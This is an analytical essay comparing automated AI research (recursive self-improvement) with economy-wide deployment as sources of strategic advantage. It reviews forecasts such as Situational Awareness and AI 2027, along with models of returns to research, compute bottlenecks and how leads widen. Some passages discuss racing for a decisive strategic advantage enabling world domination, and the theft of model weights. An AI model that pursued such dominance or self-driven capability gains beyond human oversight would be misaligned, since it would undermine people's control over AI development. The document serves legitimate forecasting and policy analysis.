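# Automated AI research or economy-wide deployment: which gives strategic advantage in AI

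## The two claims and the terms needed to compare them

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, and they also sell those models to other businesses for ordinary work. Each activity can reinforce itself. In the research loop, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In the deployment loop, wide use of AI brings in income and experience, which help developers improve their AI and buy more hardware. Analysts disagree about which loop gives a company or a country the stronger position. The answer affects how a developer divides its scarce chips between its own research and serving customers.

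AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that improves AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines it to include any use of AI that speeds up this work, however much of it people still do. AI laboratories call AI's contribution to its own improvement recursive self-improvement (RSI), and "full" RSI means that no human researchers take part. Broad automation is the use of AI for ordinary work across the economy, most of which is not research.

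### From Good to the dispute of 2025

The research loop is an old idea. In 1965, the early computer scientist I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument concerns capability and doesn't cover who would own the machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

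The idea that a government should race for such a lead became prominent only in 2024, according to Mateusz, who wrote about it for the research group Convergence Analysis. The two essays that did the most to spread it were *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee.

Three publications then set the terms of the present dispute within a few weeks in spring 2025. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI made the case for broad automation in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the research loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a scenario, with dates, that follows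 the loop from start to finish.

Specialists are split too. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off early. Toner and colleagues warned that new data might not reconcile the two views, because each makes different assumptions about how AI research works.

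### The claim for AI research

In its strongest form, the claim is that a developer has to automate only one occupation, AI research. Aschenbrenner argues in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that AI researchers do their whole job on a computer. They read papers, think of ideas, run experiments and interpret the results, so automating the job doesn't require robots or a biology laboratory. He roughly estimates that once a model can do this job, its owner can run enough copies to equal 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory when he wrote.

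The copies would look for better algorithms. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, human researchers were making algorithms about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. Automated researchers might make that decade of progress in a year or less. This timeline already accounts for the chips that experiments need, which is why Aschenbrenner expects something like a million times more research effort to raise the pace only about tenfold.

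In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast, because months would then separate roughly human-level systems from much more capable ones. Whoever holds that lead might not even need to deploy the new systems widely if their hacking abilities alone could disable a rival's forces. In the summary of the AI 2027 scenario, the leading country likewise gains a decisive technological and military advantage by default.

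Eth and Davidson defend a narrower claim. They find it plausible that AI progress could keep accelerating through better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Their main worry is that safeguards would lag behind. Their result supports Aschenbrenner's point about speed more than his point about power, because a fast developer still has to keep rivals from taking its discoveries. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that in the scenario China steals the leading company's model early in 2027 and from then on is only a few months behind.

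### The claim for broad automation

Erdil and Barnett argue that the way to create the most economic value is to automate what the economy spends the most on, and it spends about twenty times as much on labor in general as on R&D labor. They grant that a technology used only to automate R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they deny that this would be its most valuable use.

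They also argue that much of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the company that paid for it, so a company with capable AI can often earn more by renting it out for office work. They expect AI to automate ordinary jobs before research jobs. Of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, they judged that six could be done with abstract reasoning alone, while the others require things like handling samples or running studies. By the time AI can do all of these tasks, it can do most other jobs as well. This is a reason to doubt that AI will automate science before everything else. It is a weaker objection to Aschenbrenner's claim, which is about AI research, because that work is done on computers more than most science is.

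Epoch AI makes a different argument about AI research itself. Ideas need testing, tests need chips, and AI can speed up chip production only if it has spread through the semiconductor industry and probably through its suppliers. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the world that skeptics of this kind expect, in which AI improves slightly, automates slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, improves slightly again, and takes off over decades.

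Erdil and Barnett write about value and growth, so concluding that broad deployment also brings power requires a further step. The obvious one is that a richer economy can buy more of everything, including chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, formally models that step and shows how deployment and reinvestment can entrench a leader without any recursive self-improvement. The strongest version of the second claim therefore combines Epoch AI's economics with an argument like Sytsma's.

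### Value, profit and power

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating economic value, captured value and power. Economic value is what AI adds to output or saves in costs, whoever benefits. Captured value is the part of this that a company keeps as profit. Power is the ability to make others act, or to stop them from acting, against their will.

A made-up case shows that most of AI's economic value can come from one use while a developer's lead comes from another. Suppose that AI creates $1,000 billion of value in a year, $950 billion of it in ordinary work and $50 billion in AI research. Two developers, A and B, own the same number of chips and sell equally good models to the same number of customers. Each makes a profit of $40 billion on those sales, and nearly all the remaining value of the ordinary work stays with the customers. They differ only in their internal research. A's automated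 researchers make its algorithms four times as efficient every year, while B's algorithms become twice as efficient. After two years A gets 16 times as much out of each chip as at the start and B gets four times as much, so A is ahead by a factor of four. That lead came entirely from AI research, although ordinary work supplied 95% of the value.

A lead is a difference between rivals, so it must come from something one rival has and the other cannot quickly get. A source of value that both can use equally adds nothing to the lead, however large it is. Epoch AI could therefore be right about where the value lies while Aschenbrenner is right about who gets ahead. But deployment can also produce the whole lead, if laboratories A and B improve at the same rate and A earns three times B's profit and spends it on chips.

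Even a large technological lead does not by itself amount to power. The two sides draw opposite lessons from Iraq. Aschenbrenner points to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with better sensors, munitions and aircraft destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. Mateusz points to the later American war in Iraq, and to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the far stronger side failed to get the political order it wanted. Both readings can be right, because a technological lead can win battles without letting the winner run the loser's affairs at a level of sacrifice it will accept. Mateusz's other example, North Sentinel, is weaker evidence. The people of this island in the Bay of Bengal have driven off outsiders with stone-age technology, but Mateusz concedes that industrial countries have little to gain from contact.

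### Developers, holders of compute, deployers and distributors

The two loops involve different kinds of organization. A developer, such as OpenAI, trains frontier models, the most capable of their time. A holder of compute owns or controls the supply of AI chips and data centers. It can be a company such as Oracle, which rents data-center capacity to developers, or a state. A deployer, such as the bank JPMorgan Chase, uses AI in its own production or services. A distributor controls the channel through which users reach AI, such as a cloud, an operating system or an office suite. Apple is a distributor because it decides which assistant comes with the iPhone.

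Each of them can withhold something that the others want. OpenAI needs chips from companies like Oracle and users from companies like Apple. All three need paying customers, who have little to deploy without a good model. Google fills all four roles. It trains the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers, uses AI in its search engine and its programming, and controls Android, an office suite and a large cloud business. When Google gains ground, observers cannot tell from its success alone which role was responsible.

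### Compute, productivity and substitution

Compute is processing capacity for AI. Research compute runs experiments and training, and inference compute runs finished models. An automated researcher uses inference compute to think and research compute to run its experiments, so Aschenbrenner can imagine 100 million automated researchers and still worry that they will have to wait for their experiments to finish.

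Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a laboratory doubles its chips and finds a way to train an equally good model with a fifth of the computation, its effective compute grows tenfold. The measure makes progress in hardware and in algorithms comparable, but it doesn't capture every improvement. Forethought points out that OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model for conversation, an improvement that is hard to express as a saving in computation.

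AI 2027 measures the research loop by an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a developer with AI makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress. So if algorithms improve ten times as fast while the stock of chips stays the same, AI as a whole improves about five times as fast.

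Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how efficiently an economy turns labor and capital into output. If a bakery with the same staff and ovens bakes 10% more bread than last year, its TFP has risen by 10%. TFP growth is the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital don't explain. Better technology, better management, and practice on the job all raise TFP. Epoch AI's case depends on how much of this growth comes from formal R&D.

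The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. If the elasticity is very high, either input will do. The threshold is 1, below which the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other.

Suppose research progress depends equally on research effort, R, and experiments, E, both of which start at 1. With an elasticity of 1, a standard formula for progress is the square root of R × E. A million times more effort with the same experiments then gives a thousand times more progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes 1 / (0.5/R + 0.5/E), and the same increase in effort gives slightly less than twice the progress. Progress stays below double however much more effort is added. Much of the disagreement over the research loop is about which formula better describes AI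 research.

### Two kinds of decisive advantage

Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz would call a lead non-decisive if it greatly improved a country's chances in a war but still left the country having to bargain and compromise.

Decisive economic advantage (DEA), a term Sytsma introduced in February 2026, is a regime in which economic feedback widens an early lead until, barring a large outside shock, the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. Because a DEA depends on the direction in which the gap is moving, a country can be far ahead without one if its lead is shrinking, and a modest lead can be the start of one. A DEA may follow from a decisive strategic advantage or grow out of ordinary commercial success. Sytsma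 separates the capacity to dominate from the political intention to do so, and in a companion essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cautions that the model tracks income gaps and leaves out military and geopolitical power.

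## How automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one

A developer starts the research loop by using its best model for AI research. The model proposes changes to the developer's algorithms and tests them. The changes that work make the algorithms more efficient, so the same chips can run more copies of the model, run them faster, or train a more capable successor. The developer then uses these gains for further research, and the next improvement may come sooner.

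The automated workforce could be very large from the start, because training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated for Forethought in 2025 that the chips needed to train such a model could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected many millions of copies within a few years. But the first automated researchers may be inefficient. If they need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do only the work of a few thousand people. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing they need.

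It is much less clear how much faster research would go. Dario Amodei has estimated that a laboratory's human researchers achieve efficiency gains of about 400% a year. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says automation might raise this figure to only 480% if people were already finding most of the useful gains, or to 4,000% if the gains grow in step with the number of researchers. The essay considers the higher figure unlikely.

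### When the loop sustains itself

Nine economists put the loop into two equations. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write A for the efficiency of the algorithms, C for the capability of the AI, L for human research labor and T for the compute used in training. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves. Then:

Ȧ = f(A, L, C)

C = g(A, T)

In the first equation, people and AI together improve the algorithms, at a pace that also depends on how good the algorithms already are. In the second, better algorithms or more training compute make the AI more capable. The more capable AI then speeds up further improvement of the algorithms.

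Cunningham and colleagues then hold L and T fixed and ask whether the growth rate of A still rises as A rises. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. The answer depends on three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%:

- s is the change in Ȧ when A rises by 1% and capability stays the same. It is low if earlier discoveries have used up the easy ones.
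- u is the change in Ȧ when C rises by 1%.
- v is the change in C when A rises by 1%.

Acceleration sustains itself if s + u × v > 1. The threshold is 1 because growth is measured in proportion to A. If A is 1% higher and improvements also arrive 1% faster, the growth rate stays the same.

With made-up values of 0.5 for s, 0.3 for u and 2 for v, s + u × v is 1.1, and growth becomes about 7% faster each time the algorithms double in efficiency. If u is 0.2 instead, the sum is 0.9, and growth becomes about 7% slower with each doubling. Economists have found s to be well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so whether growth speeds up or slows down in AI depends on u × v, the part of the loop that runs through capability.

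Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of acceleration. Research can accelerate in this way while people still do part of it, as long as progress does not need more and more of them. Fully automated research can also fail to accelerate if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, a possibility that I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not account for.

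Acceleration can also end soon after it starts, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can speed up only one of them. Overall efficiency can then at most double, no matter how much AI improves that process.

Their numerical estimate of the condition is rough. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. In past data, multiplying effective compute by 2.7 added about 6.5 points. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, with both tripling each year. For the loop to sustain itself, a 6.5-point gain would then have to multiply research effort by 2.7 as well, or about 15% per point.

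The economists estimate that the actual return has been about 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.8, and its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The loop was therefore about 60% as strong as it needed to be. The economists think the staff's figure is too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But AI helped little at the start of this period, so the latest gains are probably worth more than the 9% average. Two of the economists, in a research note for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

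### The returns to research, r

Eth and Davidson study the case in which AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. They define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. A capability gain counts as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

Their toy model shows why r matters. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling requires six papers and the third requires 18, those doublings take three months and four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If instead the second doubling requires only three papers and the third 4.5, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continues,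 the software in the model improves without limit within eight months, though real software would reach a physical limit first.

Each doubling takes about three times as much work as the one before in the slow case, where r is about 0.6, and one and a half times as much in the fast case, where r is about 1.7. When r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so doublings keep taking the same amount of time. For any r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is 3, each takes 63% as long. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, but software whose first doubling takes a month would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year.

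The best data on r come from image recognition. Epoch AI compared gains in training efficiency with the number of researchers in that field and estimated that r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought's best guess for AI software was about 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stops growing.

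In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) derive their estimate from the image-recognition figure in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other work after the main training run adds further gains | 4 |
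| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick up the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is 0.2 above the threshold of 1, but each adjustment is a judgment, and most of them move r by more than 0.2. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve as fast as research effort grows, which amounts to an r of exactly 1. The evidence on r therefore doesn't show whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down after its initial jump.

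### How many years of progress could fit into one

Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens once a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much thinking. The simulation holds the number of chips fixed, which makes the forecast more cautious, but it also leaves out delays for safety checks and legal review, which makes it less cautious.

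At Davidson and Houlden's central values, 900 times as much thinking, from 30 times as many researchers each thinking 30 times as fast, makes research about 15 times as fast if the compute for experiments is fixed. Research speed grows with the square root of the amount of thinking, so the faster thinking multiplies it by about 5.5. The extra researchers multiply it by only 2.8, because they partly duplicate one another's work. Estimates of the speedup based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median estimate of 8 times and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

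They also had to estimate how far software could improve. A human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations, and they assume that training the first fully automated researchers would take 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient. Training could become more efficient still, since even a human expert spends only part of the day studying the relevant subject. They allow for a total gain of between 10^6-fold and 10^16-fold. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. They concede that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

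In the simulations, software improvements alone had about a 60% chance of producing at least three years of overall AI progress, measured at the recent pace, within one year, and about a 20% chance of producing at least ten. The chances of the same progress within four months were about 40% and 10%. For comparison, three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

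Most of this compression comes from the initial jump in speed. At the paper's median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. But software accounts for half of AI progress, so software that improves eight times as fast already gives four years of overall progress in a year. A developer could therefore pull far ahead even if r were slightly below 1.

Training time also slows progress. Training a frontier model can take months, and a discovery that requires retraining can't speed up research until the new model is ready. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take a third of the time and still produce a model with ten times the effective compute. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates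 how much the delay limits growth. If each extra gain in capability leads to one 1.5 times as large in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the gains can't grow faster than 1.5-fold every six months, however much research the developer does.

### From faster progress to a wider lead

A lead can widen even if automation speeds up research only once. Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B. Each automates its research at the same level of capability and then progresses four times as fast. The table measures capability in months of progress at today's pace, starting from the level at which they automate.

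| Months since A automated | A's capability | B's capability | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | −3 | 15 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 9 | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 24 |

B always stays six months behind A. But the capability gap grows to two years of progress at today's pace, because A makes that much progress in the six months between automating its own research and B doing the same. After B automates, the capability gap stays constant.

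At any moment the gap equals the progress that A has made in the past six months. If both developers keep accelerating and A reaches ten times today's pace, the gap approaches five years of progress at today's pace. If A slows down, the gap closes. At the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, six years of improvement at today's pace remain possible. At four times that pace, A would reach the limit after 18 months, and B six months later. A lead in software alone is therefore temporary. To keep an advantage, A would have to use the lead while it lasts to gain something that B can't develop six months later.

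Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that small differences in technical skill could lead to large gaps in capability. But they distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow kind. A might be two years ahead at making training cheaper but have a much smaller lead in designing weapons or running factories. Because the table uses a single number for capability, it probably overstates A's advantage outside software.

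### What leaks do to the lead

The example also assumes that B learns nothing from A. In practice B can copy published methods, hire A's staff, train on A's outputs or steal A's model, and each of these affects the gap differently.

Theft has the largest immediate effect. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. If B stole A's weights in month 6, B's capability would jump from 0 to 24, closing the gap, and B would also have A's automated researchers. Whether A could pull ahead again would depend on who had more chips to run the automated researchers and how much B knew about A's training methods.

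Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, so B usually needs access to A's model to do it. Suppose A releases each model two months after starting to use it internally, and B needs another month to distill it. B is then never more than three months behind, and the capability gap is one year instead of two. A could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the income from selling that model.

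Employees who move from A to B bring ideas and know which experiments failed, but they don't bring a trained model. B still has to train its own, so hiring narrows the gap more slowly than theft does. Published papers also give B ideas but not a trained model. If automated research is done almost entirely in private, as Hyperdimensional predicts, B will have fewer papers to learn from.

Burtsev simulated several developers at once, using illustrative values. When laboratories share little, the gap between their capabilities grows as the leader's internal gains add up. With extensive sharing, each improvement also speeds up research at other laboratories, so the field as a whole can accelerate even though no laboratory could do so alone. In his open scenario, the step from human-level AI to far more capable systems takes 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years among closed laboratories. Leaks that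 shrink a company's lead can therefore speed up everyone's progress.

### How the forecasts of Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 have fared

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* based a strategic argument on this mechanism. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on AI that is good at AI research because it wants to beat both China and its American competitors.

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both forecast faster progress than Davidson and Houlden's median. Aschenbrenner forecasts a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which amounts to about five years of overall progress. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, that is possible but less likely than three years' progress. By their rough calculation, *AI 2027* fits about ten years of progress into 13 months, and the chance of going faster than that is about 20% in their model.

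AI Futures Project has graded its *AI 2027* forecasts several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), published in February, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. AI was speeding up research less than the scenario implied, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much AI was already helping at the time of writing. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the prediction.

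In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI researcher better than the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

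A change this large in three months is a reason not to rely heavily on any one date. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to *AI 2027*, found that the scenario's writers had moved their dates for AI that outperforms the best programmers later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026. Still, the scenario's description of how fast AI would progress has held up much better than skeptics of the research loop would have expected.

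AI 2027 has been less accurate about the size of the lead. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. In February 2026, the team that wrote it put the actual lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. METR's estimates imply that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. At that speed, a two-month lead amounts to less than four months of progress at the old pace. At four times the old pace, it would amount to eight months.

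In his central forecast, Aschenbrenner called it strikingly plausible that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, a date that has not yet come. His strategic argument also depends on the leader being able to keep its discoveries secret. Evidence from 2026 counts against this for now. Aschenbrenner expected open models, whose weights anyone can download, to fall further behind the frontier, but the best of them were still only about three to six months behind.

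In *AI 2027*, the United States keeps its lead even though China steals the leading model and stays only a few months behind. For that gap to matter, very fast progress has to continue for long enough, and the leader needs many more chips than the thief, since both can run the same automated researchers after the theft. In August, the scenario's authors still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of AI compute. With so few chips, China could run fewer copies of the stolen model and test fewer of their ideas, so the American lead in the scenario depends on hardware as well as on automated research.

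## Whether compute, experiments and coordination limit the research loop

An automated researcher may think of a better training method in seconds, but to find out whether it works, it usually has to train one model with the change and one without it and compare them, which takes chips. Skeptics of the research loop therefore expect progress to go only as fast as the experiments do.

Small experiments take little compute, but their results don't always carry over to large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Training a model to reason at length, by contrast, would probably have done little for GPT-2 but matters a great deal for later models. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson calls whether improvements carry over a crux of the debate about a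 software intelligence explosion.

AI researchers also raised compute as a possible limit in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 16 interviews in which participants raised constraints, 11 included compute and five included data. Some participants thought engineers could overcome a compute shortage. Two others thought AI would produce ideas easily and that the hard part would be telling good ones from bad ones, which is the purpose of experiments.

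### The speed ceiling

A simple model of the research loop counts only thinking as an input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that such a model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter too. Economists handle two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research it is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

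Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking done by people or AI. The weight α is compute's share. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ), so ρ is 0 when the elasticity is 1 and negative when the elasticity is below 1.

Set K and L to 1 today, so that Y is also 1. Now keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and the thinking term disappears. What remains is the ceiling:

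Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal shares and a ρ of −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could make software improve only 32 times as fast as today.

Epoch AI has cited a lower elasticity of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. It corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43 and a ceiling of about 5. In his reply to Epoch AI, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets a ceiling of about 6. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

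The table shows how many times faster software would improve than it does today, using the formula with equal shares and a fixed amount of compute for experiments.

| Thinking, compared with today | Elasticity 1 (ρ = 0) | Elasticity 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | Elasticity 0.7 (ρ = −0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5 |
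| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5 |

Davidson thinks the true ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that differences within this range matter little until thinking has grown by several orders of magnitude. But the formula's results at the two ends of his range already differ by a factor of three when thinking has grown 1,000-fold.

The ceiling also depends heavily on compute's share. At a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if compute's share is one half, about 8 if it is two thirds, and about 240 if it is one third. In the online discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson defends equal shares because companies pay top researchers very high salaries while those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input is clearly scarcer. That makes equal shares a reasonable guess, but it doesn't rule out the other two values.

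A ceiling of 5 would still matter strategically. With a fixed stock of chips, AI as a whole would improve about two and a half times as fast as today, so a developer that automated its research six months before a rival could make 15 months of progress, at today's pace, in those six months. The developer couldn't sustain this speed, because once thinking is abundant, the pace depends on experiments, and each improvement takes more experiments to find than the last.

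### What AI companies' spending shows

An elasticity measured in factories may not apply to AI laboratories. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI laboratories from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company does its research with the cheapest mix of staff and compute, and they infer the elasticity from how much compute per employee rises when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price of compute halves, an elasticity of 1 means that compute per employee doubles, and an elasticity of 0 means that it doesn't change.

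Whitfill and Wu found opposite results depending on how they defined the input other than labor. When they used research compute itself, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. As compute became much cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their costs. This happens when compute and people can easily replace each other, in which case limited compute would not put a ceiling on the research loop.

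Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute. Because training runs had grown, the price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. Wages still made up a smaller share of costs, so companies had kept paying for experiments instead of replacing them with more staff. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

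The choice between these two results largely decides whether a software intelligence explosion is possible in Whitfill and Wu's model:

Ȧ = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F combines compute and thinking using the speed-ceiling formula, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort, and φ measures how past discoveries affect the next ones. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute keeps F below a ceiling, so growth can accelerate without limit only if φ is above 1. With φ above 1, discoveries would make later ones so much easier that human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, unlimited acceleration only requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which they consider possible.

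The data are too weak to show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This particularly weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation they fit to the data.

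Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly vary how much labor and compute research teams get. A cheaper version would vary AI labor instead of human labor. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Davidson gives several reasons to think that AI research depends less on compute than factories do on machines. In many studies of factories, the ratio of labor to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while the research loop could multiply the amount of thinking by millions. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as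 good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. If that is right, a ceiling of 5 or 6 on the speedup from unlimited superhuman researchers looks too low.

Organizations can also adapt. Studies that cover longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, and the economist Chad Jones has suggested that people eventually invent methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast automated researchers might invent such methods in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the process more efficient. Davidson therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and has some doubts about one below 30. He bases these judgments on thinking through such possibilities and talking to AI researchers, not on measurements.

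His strongest reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for thinking. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Thinking and experiments then grow together, and the limit on progress disappears. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, both inputs to F would rise in step with A, so φ + λ would only have to exceed 1, whatever the elasticity.

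This reply fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the developer's biggest training run. When training becomes twice as efficient, the developer can train a more capable model with the same chips. An experiment nearly as large as that new training run still takes as many chips as before, so the developer can't run more of them.

Davidson answers that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen because the world's supply of AI chips grew more slowly than the largest training runs. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against one of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have partly made up for the fall in experiments.

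### What the growth of compute since 2012 suggests

In the discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a critic uses the history of AI research to argue against a low elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. In the 13 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, the compute available for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labor grew by only three or four. The critic argues that if the two inputs couldn't easily replace each other, compute should by now be so plentiful relative to labor that adding more achieves almost nothing, yet researchers still want more of it.

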